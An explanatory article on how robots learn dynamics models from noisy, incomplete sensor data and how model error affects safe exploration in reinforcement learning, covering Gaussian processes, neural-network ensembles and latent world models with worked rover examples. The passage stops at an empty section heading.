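# Learning a robot's dynamics from sensor data in unknown environments, and what model error does to safe reinforcement learning

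## What is a learned dynamics model, and why does safe exploration need one?

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the action it takes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (here a robot and its control program) improves by trial and error. A learned dynamics model lets the robot estimate the result of an action before trying it, which matters most when a trial can end badly. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the data needed for learning without breaking a safety constraint in the process, and much of the research on it depends on learned dynamics models. Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the robot then does, and in safe exploration a large enough error can destroy the robot.

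### States, actions and safety constraints

At each time step the robot is in a state s, takes an action a, arrives in a next state s′ and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The usual formalism is the Markov decision process (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2020), in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. The state is any set of quantities for which this holds. An observation is what the sensors report, which may be noisy and may leave out part of the state. For example, a robot with a forward-facing camera cannot see what is behind it, though it can remember what it saw there a moment ago. Learning the dynamics model is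 ordinary supervised learning, with recorded pairs (s, a) as inputs and the recorded s′ as the target. Control engineers call this system identification.

Suppose a small rover is driving towards a drop and must brake before the edge. Its state consists of its distance to the edge and its speed v. With the wheels locked, friction slows it at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between wheel and ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting the kinetic energy ½mv² equal to the work done by friction gives a stopping distance of v²/(2μg), which doesn't depend on the mass m. At 3 m/s, the rover stops in 0.76 m if μ is 0.6, but needs 1.53 m if μ is 0.3. If it is one metre from the edge at that speed, it can stop in time only if μ is above 0.46. Ordinary sensors don't measure μ, so the rover has to learn it from the way it moves. In a dynamics model with time steps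 of 0.1 s, μ determines how much speed the rover loses in one step of full braking. It slows from 3 m/s to 2.41 m/s if μ is 0.6, but only to 2.71 m/s if μ is 0.3.

Researchers write safety constraints in two main forms, both of which Brunke, Greeff and colleagues review in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021). One is a forbidden set of states, the failure set. For the rover it contains every state in which the distance to the edge is zero or less. The constraint may be hard, so that the robot must stay out of the set at every time step, or probabilistic, so that it must stay out with at least some probability p. The other form attaches a cost c(s, a) to undesirable states and actions and limits the expected total over a run of T steps:

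J_c(π) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] ≤ d.

Brunke and colleagues place this limit on expected cost in the weakest of their three levels of safety, and the rover example shows why. If going over the edge has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and everything else has a cost of 0, then J_c is the probability of a fall, and a limit of d = 0.01 permits an average of one fall per hundred runs. Safe exploration requires the limit to hold for every policy the robot tries while learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as J_c(π_n, f) ≤ d for every training episode n, where f is the true dynamics. Over a thousand episodes, this still permits an average of ten falls, which is too many for someone with only one rover.

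Staying safe also means staying out of many states that are not failures yet. Half a metre from the edge at 3 m/s, on ground with a friction of 0.6, the rover has not fallen, but no action will now prevent the fall. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give a homelier case: a robot arm that yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets has doomed the sweets to spill before any of them has left the bag. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory on which they draw, finds such states with a recursion. Let h(s) be a margin that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. Then

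V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

and V(s) is negative exactly where the robot will fail whatever it does. A designer can write down h for the rover without knowing anything about friction. The doomed states are another matter, because the recursion contains f. Whoever wants to know where the point of no return lies needs a dynamics model of some kind.

### The circular problem

Most reinforcement learning methods do not account for this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), a research agenda for the field, includes safe exploration because an exploring agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand well. Such an action can at worst lower the score in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Common exploration rules do not try to avoid such damage. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max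 assumes that any action the agent has not tried enough will earn the highest possible reward. A rover using R-max would therefore treat driving over the drop as promising until it had done so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that more sophisticated exploration methods, which follow one coherent plan for a long time, could do more harm than random ones.

The mathematics behind these rules assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" under this assumption. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that almost all proofs of efficient exploration rely on it. A crashed helicopter or a rover at the bottom of a drop cannot recover on its own, so the proofs do not apply to such robots, though authors tend to present ergodicity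 as a harmless technical condition. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) weakens the condition somewhat. It requires only that the agent can escape from every state and return to the states that the best policy keeps visiting, but a fatal state violates even this requirement.

The robot needs data to find out which actions are safe, but it needs to know which actions are safe to gather that data safely. Vignola and colleagues treat every interaction with an unknown system as exploratory because its consequences are uncertain. They observe that without prior knowledge, no policy can be certified as safe. A better learning algorithm can't remove this limit, so safe exploration requires an assumption. Theirs is that at least one policy satisfies the constraint, with some margin, under every dynamics that the prior knowledge allows.

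The rover can meet a requirement of this kind. Suppose its designers are sure that μ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The frictions in that range make up the rover's set of plausible models, the dynamics that the data and the prior assumptions have not ruled out. Under these models, the stopping distance from 3 m/s is between 0.57 m and 2.29 m, but from 1 m/s it is at most 0.25 m. The rover can therefore safely make a test stop from 1 m/s, starting half a metre from the edge. Suppose it stops in 8.5 cm, give or take 1 cm. That leaves frictions between 0.54 and 0.68. Since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the rover would need about 0.68 m to 0.86 m to stop from 3 m/s. A stop from 3 m/s that begins one metre from the edge, which could not be justified before the test, is now safe under every remaining model. The 1 cm measurement error becomes a 9 cm error in the predicted distance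 at 3 m/s, and the inference assumes that friction is the same at both speeds and on both patches of ground.

The designers could forbid the rover to go near the edge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* grants that hard-coded rules like this work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A search-and-rescue robot can fail in too many ways for that. Two of the paper's alternatives depend on a dynamics model. In bounded exploration, the agent moves freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm, and uses the model to check whether an action would take it outside. With trusted policy oversight, the agent may take any action from which a trusted policy could still recover, so a helicopter may dive as long as it can pull out in time. For the rover, the trusted policy, or backup controller, is full braking, which works if the stopping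 distance, v²/(2μg), is shorter than the distance to the edge.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration more broadly, as minimising the harm that arises from a learning process. It discusses accidents with automated vehicles that were in effect being tested in public. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed missing safety measures and, in one case, the company's "inadequate safety culture", problems that a better dynamics model would not fix.

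### What the model has to provide

Safe exploration needs a model that can make predictions about states the robot has never visited. The simplest learned model, a table, cannot do this. It estimates the probability of reaching s′ from s under action a as the number of times this has happened divided by the number of times the robot has taken a in s. The table has no estimate for a pair (s, a) the robot has never tried, so a rover with such a model could learn what happens at the edge only by driving over it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require beliefs in which the uncertainties about different states are correlated, so that what the robot sees in one place changes its predictions for another.

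A learned model must also estimate how uncertain its predictions are, because averaging the plausible models can hide a danger. Suppose a rover must climb a slope to get home, and it is equally likely that its wheels grip well enough to climb the slope every time or that they never do. The average model gives each attempt a one-half chance of success. Under that model, going down the slope is safe, because a rover that keeps trying will eventually get back up. In fact, the rover has a one-half chance of being stuck at the bottom permanently. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small decision process with this property and conclude that expected transition probabilities do not contain enough information to judge safety.

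The slope also shows the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. A single attempt on the slope would show whether the rover can climb it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data the robot collects. If the wheels gripped on a random half of all attempts, a thousand attempts would not make the next one easier to predict. The average model gives a probability of one half in both cases, but the rover is safe in only one of them.

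Moldovan and Abbeel define safety in a way that accounts for epistemic uncertainty. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody recalls the robot, a single return policy brings it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief about the dynamics. The return policy has to be the same for all plausible models because the robot doesn't know which one is correct. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. They therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The stricter condition uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. In their terrain experiments, a move either succeeds or fails depending on unseen heights, and the penalty is 2q(1 − q), where q is the believed probability of success. This gives 0.5 for the slope above, about 0.02 for a move that is 99%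 sure to work, and zero for a certain one. They found this penalty to be about twice as large as necessary, which makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be.

They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using height maps of a real area of 2 km by 1 km, with 15,000 time steps and a rule that the rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45. They scored exploration by how much it reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the height map. With ordinary exploration, the rover got stuck in a crater almost at once and scored 3,214. With the safety constraint, it scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Imposing the 0.98 constraint on the average model, without the penalty, did as badly as having no constraint. The rover thus learned more when it explored safely, because it gathers no data once it is stuck. The test covered one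 patch of ground, slope was the only hazard, and the dynamics were known apart from the heights, so we can infer little from it about a robot that has to learn how its own wheels behave. Four years later, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtained similar guarantees of return with less computation, using an algorithm that tries only state-action pairs already known to satisfy the constraint.

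### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values of the unknown function at two inputs x and x′ go together. For a dynamics model an input is a state and an action, and the output is one coordinate of the next state; each coordinate usually gets its own Gaussian process. The customary kernel, as Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues explain in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), is the squared exponential,

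k(x, x′) = λ exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where λ is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Given N inputs with measured outputs y and noise of variance σ_w², the prediction at a new input x has

mean m(x) = kₓᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹y and variance σ(x)² = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹kₓ.

Here K is the N × N table of kernel values between the data points, kₓ is the list of kernel values between x and each data point, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data.

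With a single data point the matrices shrink to numbers. Let the prior variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.01, and let r be the distance from the data point in length scales. Then the variance is 1 − exp(−r²)/1.01, and the predictions look like this:

| Distance from the data point (length scales) | Mean, as a fraction of the measured value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
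| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

One length scale away from a measurement, most of the prior uncertainty has returned, and three length scales away the measurement has almost no effect. Suppose the rover models the speed it loses per braking step as a function of its current speed, with a length scale of 1 m/s, and has a single measurement at 1 m/s. At 3 m/s its standard deviation is 0.99, almost what it was before the test. Yet the stopping-distance formula used a test at 1 m/s to predict the stopping distance at 3 m/s to within 9 cm. The formula's prediction is more precise entirely because the formula assumes that one number governs braking at every speed, while the Gaussian process assumes only that similar speeds behave similarly. A stronger assumption lets the robot learn more about safety from each experiment, but it does more damage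 if it is false.

In practice, engineers combine the two. Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics into a nominal part, which contains the prior knowledge, and an unknown part, which is learned from data. The rover's nominal part could be the braking formula with μ = 0.6, and the Gaussian process would then learn only the deviations from it. Methods with safety guarantees multiply σ(x) by a suitable factor to bound those deviations.

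The measured values y do not appear in the formula for the variance. With the kernel fixed, σ(x) depends on where the robot has collected data, so a surprising measurement changes the standard deviation no more than an expected one at the same place. The measured values can affect σ(x) only through the settings λ, ℓ and σ_w², which practitioners usually choose by maximising the likelihood of the data. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can stop at a poor local solution. They still recommend Gaussian process regression because it is accurate on small data sets, which are all a careful robot has. Its weaknesses are that the matrix K gains a row and a column with every data point, and that the usual kernels assume smooth dynamics, which suits a wheel rolling over level ground better than one hitting a stone.

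### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks cope with large data sets and abrupt changes but tend to overfit small data sets, and a single network does not indicate where it lacks training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with an ensemble of five networks that learn the same task. Each network trains on its own set of N transitions, drawn at random with replacement from the N recorded ones. It outputs a mean and a variance for each prediction, and training penalises both errors in the mean and a variance that is larger or smaller than the noise in the data.

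The disagreement among the members then serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the version that Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues use in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), it is the variance of the predicted means m₁, …, m_K around their average m̄:

D(s, a) = [(m₁ − m̄)² + … + (m_K − m̄)²]/(K − 1).

The ensemble members start from different random weights and train on the data in a different order, so their predictions differ on inputs outside the training set. Adding such inputs to the training set makes the predictions converge.

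Suppose five networks predict the rover's speed after one step of full braking from 3 m/s, and on familiar ground they give 2.38, 2.40, 2.41, 2.42 and 2.44 m/s. The average is 2.41 and the disagreement is 0.0005. On ground that is new to them they give 2.11, 2.31, 2.41, 2.51 and 2.71. The average has not moved, but the disagreement is now 0.05, a hundred times as much. Let each network also report a noise variance of 0.0025 in both places. The average of the reported variances estimates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part. On the familiar ground the noise dominates, and further braking tests there would teach the rover very little. On the new ground nearly all of the uncertainty is ignorance, which tests would reduce. (The five networks may also agree on a wrong answer.)

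Chua and colleagues tested single networks and ensembles, with and without noise prediction, on four simulated control tasks. The ensembles that predicted noise did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, and the single network that didn't predict noise did worst. A Gaussian process did slightly better at pole balancing but was too slow to run on the other three tasks. On a simulated two-legged runner, the noise-predicting ensemble needed an eighth as much data as one leading method that learns no dynamics model, and less than a hundredth as much as another. None of the tasks included a safety constraint, so the results bear on safe exploration only indirectly, in that a robot that needs fewer trials has fewer chances to fail.

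*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) notes that the formula for disagreement does not contain the next state. The robot can therefore compute disagreement before it acts, which matters for safety. Sekar and colleagues send their simulated robots towards high disagreement, because there is most to learn there. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead treats high disagreement as a failure in itself and steers the robot away from it. A safe explorer has to do some of each. Vignola and colleagues have the robot collect a minimum amount of information in every episode while its policy satisfies the cost limit in all of the sampled dynamics at once.

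### Latent world models

Gaussian processes and ensembles, as described so far, take the state as their input. A robot with a camera has only images. In the simulated driving task of Nakamura and colleagues a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels amounts to 49,152 numbers, and most of them have nothing to do with where the car will be next. A latent world model compresses the observations into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state z (544 numbers in their case), and predicts how that list changes. For safety purposes it has three parts:

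- The encoder combines the latest observation o with the model's own prediction of the current latent state and produces an updated z. The prediction carries forward what earlier images showed, so the encoder has a memory of sorts.
- The latent dynamics predict the next z from the current z and the action. Applied over and over without new images, they produce an imagined future.
- The failure classifier h(z) is negative where the latent state represents a failure.

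The classifier h is needed because no entry of z is the distance to the edge. People or a simulator label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes h above a small positive value for safe images and below the negative of that value for failed ones. The recursion for V(s) works as before, with h replacing the true margin and the latent dynamics replacing the true f. It also covers hazards, such as spilled sweets, for which nobody could write a formula.

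The circular problem is more acute here because the classifier needs images of failures, which someone has to produce. Nakamura and colleagues include unsafe demonstrations in the training data. Seo and colleagues also use an offline data set with failure labels, but note that such data can miss some hazards without unlimited unsafe exploration. They therefore train an ensemble to imitate the latent dynamics and measure its disagreement by subtracting the members' average uncertainty from the ensemble's total uncertainty, which leaves only the epistemic part. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) does not make that separation. It draws several samples from a single stochastic model, treats them as an ensemble and uses their spread as a bonus for exploring, so the bonus also includes any randomness the model has learned.

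Every step after the encoder depends on what information the encoder keeps. Nakamura and colleagues concede that even a perfect solution would assure only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports the more worrying possibility that an encoder trained only to make its next latent state predictable can reach the minimum of its training objective while discarding every unstable mode of the system, meaning the motions that grow unless corrected. If the rover's encoder maps bare rock and dust-covered rock to the same z, the latent dynamics predict the same stopping distance for both.

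## What do sensor noise and missing information do to the model?

The usual formulas for fitting a dynamics model treat the recorded states as exact. Scampicchio and colleagues note that most work on predictive control assumes the robot observes its whole state without noise. A real robot has only its sensor readings, which can be noisy and incomplete. Noise biases the fitted model in a predictable direction, so an engineer who knows how noisy the sensor is can correct some of the error. A missing quantity is worse, because the data may contain no sign that anything is missing.

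### Why noisy inputs flatten the model

Ordinary regression assumes that only the outputs are noisy. This is reasonable for a forty-year record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, where the concentrations contain measurement errors but the dates are known accurately. The assumption fails for a robot because each sensor reading is both the output of one time step and the input to the next, so any error in it enters the data twice.

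The simplest example has a state consisting of one number x, say the tilt of a pole that the robot is balancing, and the dynamics x′ = ax. If a is above 1, a tilt grows from step to step. If a is between 0 and 1, it dies away. The robot records z = x + e and z′ = x′ + e′, where e and e′ are independent sensor errors with mean zero and variance n². Let the states in the data have mean zero and variance s². Least squares then estimates a as the average of zz′ divided by the average of z². The product in the numerator is

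zz′ = (x + e)(ax + e′) = ax² + xe′ + aex + ee′.

With enough data the last three terms average out to zero, which leaves as². In the denominator, z² = x² + 2xe + e², and here only the middle term averages out. The fitted slope therefore tends to

a · s²/(s² + n²).

The output error e′ drops out of the result, but the input error remains because its square is never negative and so cannot average out. The input noise spreads the readings over a wider range than the true states, so the same rise in output gives a shallower slope.

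With a = 1.1, s² = 4 and n² = 1, the fitted slope is 1.1 × 4/5 = 0.88. Because this slope is below 1, the model predicts that the pole will right itself when it is actually falling over.

More data makes this worse, because the epistemic uncertainty shrinks around the wrong slope. The usual formula gives the fitted slope a standard error of about 0.63/√N for N recorded pairs. After 100 pairs, the range of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.75 to 1.01, so an engineer could not quite rule out that tilts grow. After 10,000 pairs, it runs from 0.87 to 0.89, and the true value lies 35 standard errors away. An ensemble would not help, since every member trained on these data would learn a slope near 0.88. The estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty is also wrong. The scatter around the fitted line has a variance of 1.97, about twice the sensor's own noise, because the regression treats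 the effect of the input errors as noise in the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty*, use the statistical term for this setting, errors-in-variables, and warn that it can lead to "optimistically narrow posterior intervals and biased decisions".

A small amount of noise can make the model predict that the pole's tilt will decay when it actually grows. The fitted slope falls below 1 as soon as n² exceeds (a − 1)s², which for a = 1.1 is a tenth of the variance of the states. Sampling faster lowers this threshold. With time steps half as long, the same pole has a = √1.1, or about 1.05, so noise with a twentieth of the states' variance is enough. Cautious exploration also makes the model more optimistic, because a robot that never lets the pole tilt far collects states with a small s². If s² is 1 instead of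 4, the fitted slope drops to 0.55.

The error in this example is easy to correct if the noise variance, n², is known. The robot can measure it by standing still and taking the variance of a few hundred readings. Subtracting n² from the variance of the recorded inputs corrects the estimate to 4.4/(5 − 1) = 1.1. But most dynamics are not a straight line through the origin, and no single factor corrects the whole model in those cases.

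### Corrections for Gaussian processes

McHutchon and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise* (2011), start from the observation that an input error matters only where the function is steep. If the recorded input is off by ε and the function has slope g there, the output is off by about gε. They therefore leave the recorded inputs as they are and enlarge the output noise instead. In place of the single noise variance σ_w², data point i gets

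σ_w² + g_i²σ_x²,

where σ_x² is the variance of the input noise and g_i is the slope of the Gaussian process's own mean at that point. The slopes depend on the fit and the fit depends on the slopes, so training alternates between the two. The algorithm fits an ordinary Gaussian process, reads off its slopes, adds the extra variance and adjusts all the settings, σ_x² among them, to make the data as likely as possible. Then it takes the slopes of the new fit and repeats. Nobody has to measure the sensor noise beforehand.

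Suppose the rover is learning how much speed it loses in one braking step at different places, always starting from 3 m/s. It loses 0.59 m/s on rock and 0.29 m/s on gravel, and the loss changes from one value to the other over 20 cm at the border. Its position readings have a standard deviation of 5 cm. This position error makes no difference in the middle of the rock or gravel, but at the border it adds an error of about 0.07 m/s to the recorded speed loss. An ordinary Gaussian process has one noise level for the whole map, so it overestimates the noise on uniform ground and underestimates it at the border, where it is most important to recognize that the prediction is poor.

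McHutchon and Rasmussen's test on a near-square wave, which is flat apart from a few steep flanks, shows the same pattern. They added noise to 60 data points, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the outputs and 0.3 in the inputs. The ordinary Gaussian process estimated the output noise at 0.16, about three times the true value, and gave wide error bars everywhere. The corrected one estimated the output noise at 0.052 and the input noise at 0.305, and its error bars were narrow on the flats and wide on the flanks. The predicted means hardly differed, so the method mainly improves the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

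The method does not help with the falling pole. Where the slope is constant, the extra variance is the same at every data point, and the method reduces to an ordinary Gaussian process with a larger noise setting. McHutchon and Rasmussen acknowledge this, and they chose a long time step for their test on a simulated pendulum because the motion is almost linear over a short one. Even then, the method estimated the noise in the angular velocity at 0.8 or more, when the true value was 0.4. The limitation with nearly linear motion is awkward for robotics, where controllers usually run at short time steps.

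Wolff, Lopez and Müller (2024), in *Gaussian Processes with Noisy Regression Inputs for Dynamical Systems*, extend the method to account for each sensor error entering a trajectory twice, first in an output and then in the next input. If the sensor reads r too high at step i, the output of the previous step is r too high. The same reading is the input to the next step, where it makes the model's prediction g_i r too high, so the next reading falls below the prediction by that amount. The two deviations have opposite signs when g_i is positive. Wolff and colleagues calculate their covariance as −g_i n² and enter it in the matrix K, just above and just below the diagonal. For the falling pole, consecutive deviations have a correlation of about −0.5, which is too strong to ignore. Unlike the extra variance, this covariance can't be replaced by a plain noise setting when the slope is constant.

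Their first comparison uses a model of population growth similar to the falling pole, with a slope that declines gradually from 1.1 for a small population to 0.9. They fitted three Gaussian processes to three noisy trajectories of 100 steps and measured the mean squared error at 500 random test points. The 2011 method did slightly worse than the ordinary Gaussian process. The extended one had a substantially lower error than both, especially when the sensor noise was high. It also had the lowest error at every noise level on a simulated chemical reactor, a two-link robot arm and a pole on a cart, each learned from three trajectories of 50 samples.

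Because one sensor error affects the predictions for all coordinates of the state, the extension cannot use a separate Gaussian process for each coordinate. For a four-dimensional state, the single large matrix takes about sixteen times as much computation as four small ones. Experimenters could avoid the extra covariance by using only every second pair of readings, but that discards half the data, and a careful robot has little to spare. Wolff and colleagues report only how close the predicted means came to the truth, so their comparisons do not show whether the standard deviations, which matter as much for safety, improved.

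*Nonlinear Modelling and Control using Gaussian Processes* (McHutchon, 2014) shows most clearly how much these problems affect a robot's behaviour. The thesis examines Pilco, a method that fits a Gaussian process to recorded transitions, simulates a policy in that model and improves the policy by gradient descent. Pilco had learned to swing up a real pendulum and to balance a unicycle in a noise-free simulation. McHutchon then added sensor noise to the simulated unicycle at four levels, scaled from standard deviations of about one degree for angles and one centimetre for positions. With a Gaussian process fitted directly to the noisy readings, Pilco never balanced the unicycle satisfactorily at any level, and it made no noticeable progress at the two highest. When McHutchon replaced this model with a state-space model, which treats the true states as unknowns and estimates them together with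 the dynamics, Pilco learned policies that stabilised the unicycle in a good share of the trials at three of the levels and clearly improved at the fourth.

Some trials still failed, probably because the noise also reached the policy, which chose each action from the latest raw reading. Engineers can filter the readings or design controllers that tolerate a bounded error in the estimated state, but neither corrects a model that has already learned the wrong slope.

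All of these methods assume errors that average to zero, but errors from drift do not. A rover that works out its position by counting wheel turns accumulates an error that points the same way for minutes at a time, and a larger variance does not correct a map that has shifted by 30 cm. Qureshi, Ogri and colleagues (2026), in *Input Bias Correction in Gaussian Process Regression*, treat the shift and the random error separately. When a better position estimate arrives, from GPS for example, they multiply the estimated shift at each data point by the local slope and subtract the product from the measured value. They account for the remaining random error in the variance, as in the 2011 method. In a simulation and in a test with a mobile robot that mapped the light intensity in a room, this gave more accurate predictions than the methods that only enlarge the variance, with about a tenth of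 the computation needed to fit the Gaussian process again. The correction works only for shifts that are small compared with the length scale, and the map stays shifted until a better position estimate arrives.

### Information the sensors do not carry

A quantity missing from every single reading can sometimes be worked out from several readings. A rover that measures only its position can compute its speed from two readings. If they are 0.1 s apart and each has an error of 1 cm, the speed has an error of 14 cm/s, which at 3 m/s on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.6 shifts the predicted stopping distance by 7 cm. Scampicchio and colleagues review models that use this idea to predict the next reading from several earlier readings and actions. The rover can also work out the friction coefficient by making a test stop, but some other quantities don't affect the readings until it is too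 late to respond.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study safety constraints that depend on something the robot's observations may not show, such as temperature. An engineer who defines the state by hand can include an unmeasured temperature, and an estimator can then track how uncertain it is. The paper calls this a known unknown. A latent world model learns its state from the observations. If the temperature does not show in the images, the latent state may leave it out, and then the model does not represent that uncertainty. Kim and colleagues distinguish two forms of the problem. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the robot is violating a constraint now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but do not let the robot foresee it.

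To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and keep it from getting hotter than 72 °C. They recorded 180 trajectories of a person steering the arm and trained two world models, one on ordinary camera images and one on both camera and infrared images. In each model they trained a safety filter, a component that checks every proposed action and substitutes a safer one when it predicts failure. The arm's own policy was to leave the pan where it was. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of the trials.

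The camera-only filter failed because its replacement action was to leave the pan on the hotplate. On average it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared, though at widely varying temperatures. A simulation in the same work suggests how a filter can learn such an action. A vehicle starts on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats, but the camera images show burn marks only after it has left. The policy trained with infrared images accelerated off the disc, while the policy trained on camera images alone stopped and stayed there. In the camera-only world model, staying on the disc never leads to an image of a burnt vehicle, so staying looks safe.

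The prediction gap came up in a second task, in which the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. A spill is visible to the camera, but a full bottle looks like an empty one beforehand. A touch sensor on the gripper can distinguish them. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. The model with touch made that mistake once. The lack of information about the contents does not fully explain the camera-only result. Half of the training trajectories used an empty bottle, so without that information the model should still have predicted a spill probability near one half for any tilt that would empty a full bottle.

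The bottle example also shows that whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the sensors. The bottle's contents are not random, but they are effectively random to a robot with only a camera, because more images of closed bottles would not make the next spill easier to predict. One touch reading removes most of the uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement would not reveal that information is missing, because it falls as images accumulate, even if they contain no information about the contents.

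### Measuring what is missing

Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps that needs only recorded data. Let Y be the label, safe or failed, and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y|X) is what remains afterwards. The measure is

[H(Y) − H(Y|X)]/H(Y),

which is 0 if the observation says nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. They estimate a lower bound on it by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and checking how well its probabilities match the labels.

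| | Wax, camera | Wax, infrared | Rice, camera | Rice, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.962 | 0.221 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| Accuracy, both labels weighted equally | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.687 |

Accuracy would have been a poor measure for the wax. If only one recorded moment in ten is a failure, a classifier that labels every moment "safe" is 90% accurate but detects no failures, so an accuracy of 87% does not show that a classifier can detect them. The share of uncertainty removed does show the difference between the two cameras. For the rice, it gives the ordinary camera an almost perfect score because it measures uncertainty about the present moment, and the camera shows spills as they happen.

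Finding gaps in a model's predictions therefore requires another test. Kim and colleagues gave each model three recorded time steps, let it predict the next sixteen without further observations, and compared its predictions with the real outcomes. Over all the rice data, the two models again looked almost equally good because most motions are easy to judge. But where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. An average over a whole test set can hide the cases in which a robot gets into trouble.

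### What the remedies achieved and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues asked how far a robot can get if it has the extra sensor only during training. For the wax they trained a third world model, which received camera images alone but had to reconstruct both the camera and the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. (Twenty successes out of twenty are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%, by their own 95% interval.)

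The filter that had infrared input only during training learned what to do but not when to do it. Its measure of safety information stayed low, at 0.15, because no training method can put the temperature into a camera image. With infrared input, the filter stepped in at about 71 ± 1.5 °C, just below the limit. With infrared only in training, it stepped in at about 67 ± 4 °C, so the wax never burned but often came off the heat too soon.

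For the rice, they kept the same model and changed the predicted spill probability at which the controller stops a pour. They set this threshold with conformal prediction, which uses previously observed errors to set error margins with a guaranteed rate of coverage. From the probabilities the model had predicted before each of 50 recorded spills, they chose a threshold that would let through about 12% of such spills. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so with the camera alone the controller had to stop any pour with a predicted risk above 2%.

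With these thresholds, both controllers spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which cannot spill, the controller with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only controller allowed 18%. The camera-only controller therefore allowed pours from empty bottles hardly more often than from full ones. Calibration made it about as safe as the controller with touch, but only by making it refuse most pours. The calibration data also came from 50 real spills. That is acceptable with rice, but not with a rover, which could be destroyed by a single fall.

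*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows that some of these refusals are unavoidable. It divides the latent states and actions into small cells and considers filters that make one decision per cell. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe transitions, such a filter must either allow them all or refuse them all. With the encoder that confuses bare and dusty rock, one cell might hold 90 stops on bare rock that ended safely and 10 on dusty rock that ended over the edge. To prevent all 10 falls, the filter must also refuse the 90 safe stops. The paper defines the overlap as the share of all safe transitions that lie in mixed cells. A filter that blocks every recorded failure must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions.

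A better encoder can reduce the overlap only if the images contain the missing information. If the images show the dust but the first encoder discarded it, a second encoder trained on safety labels can recover it. In a simulated navigation task, a separate encoder of this kind had the lowest overlap of three designs, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions. Images of the opaque bottle don't show whether there is rice inside, so the robot needs the touch sensor or some other way to find out.

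## Why do learned models fail on unfamiliar terrain?

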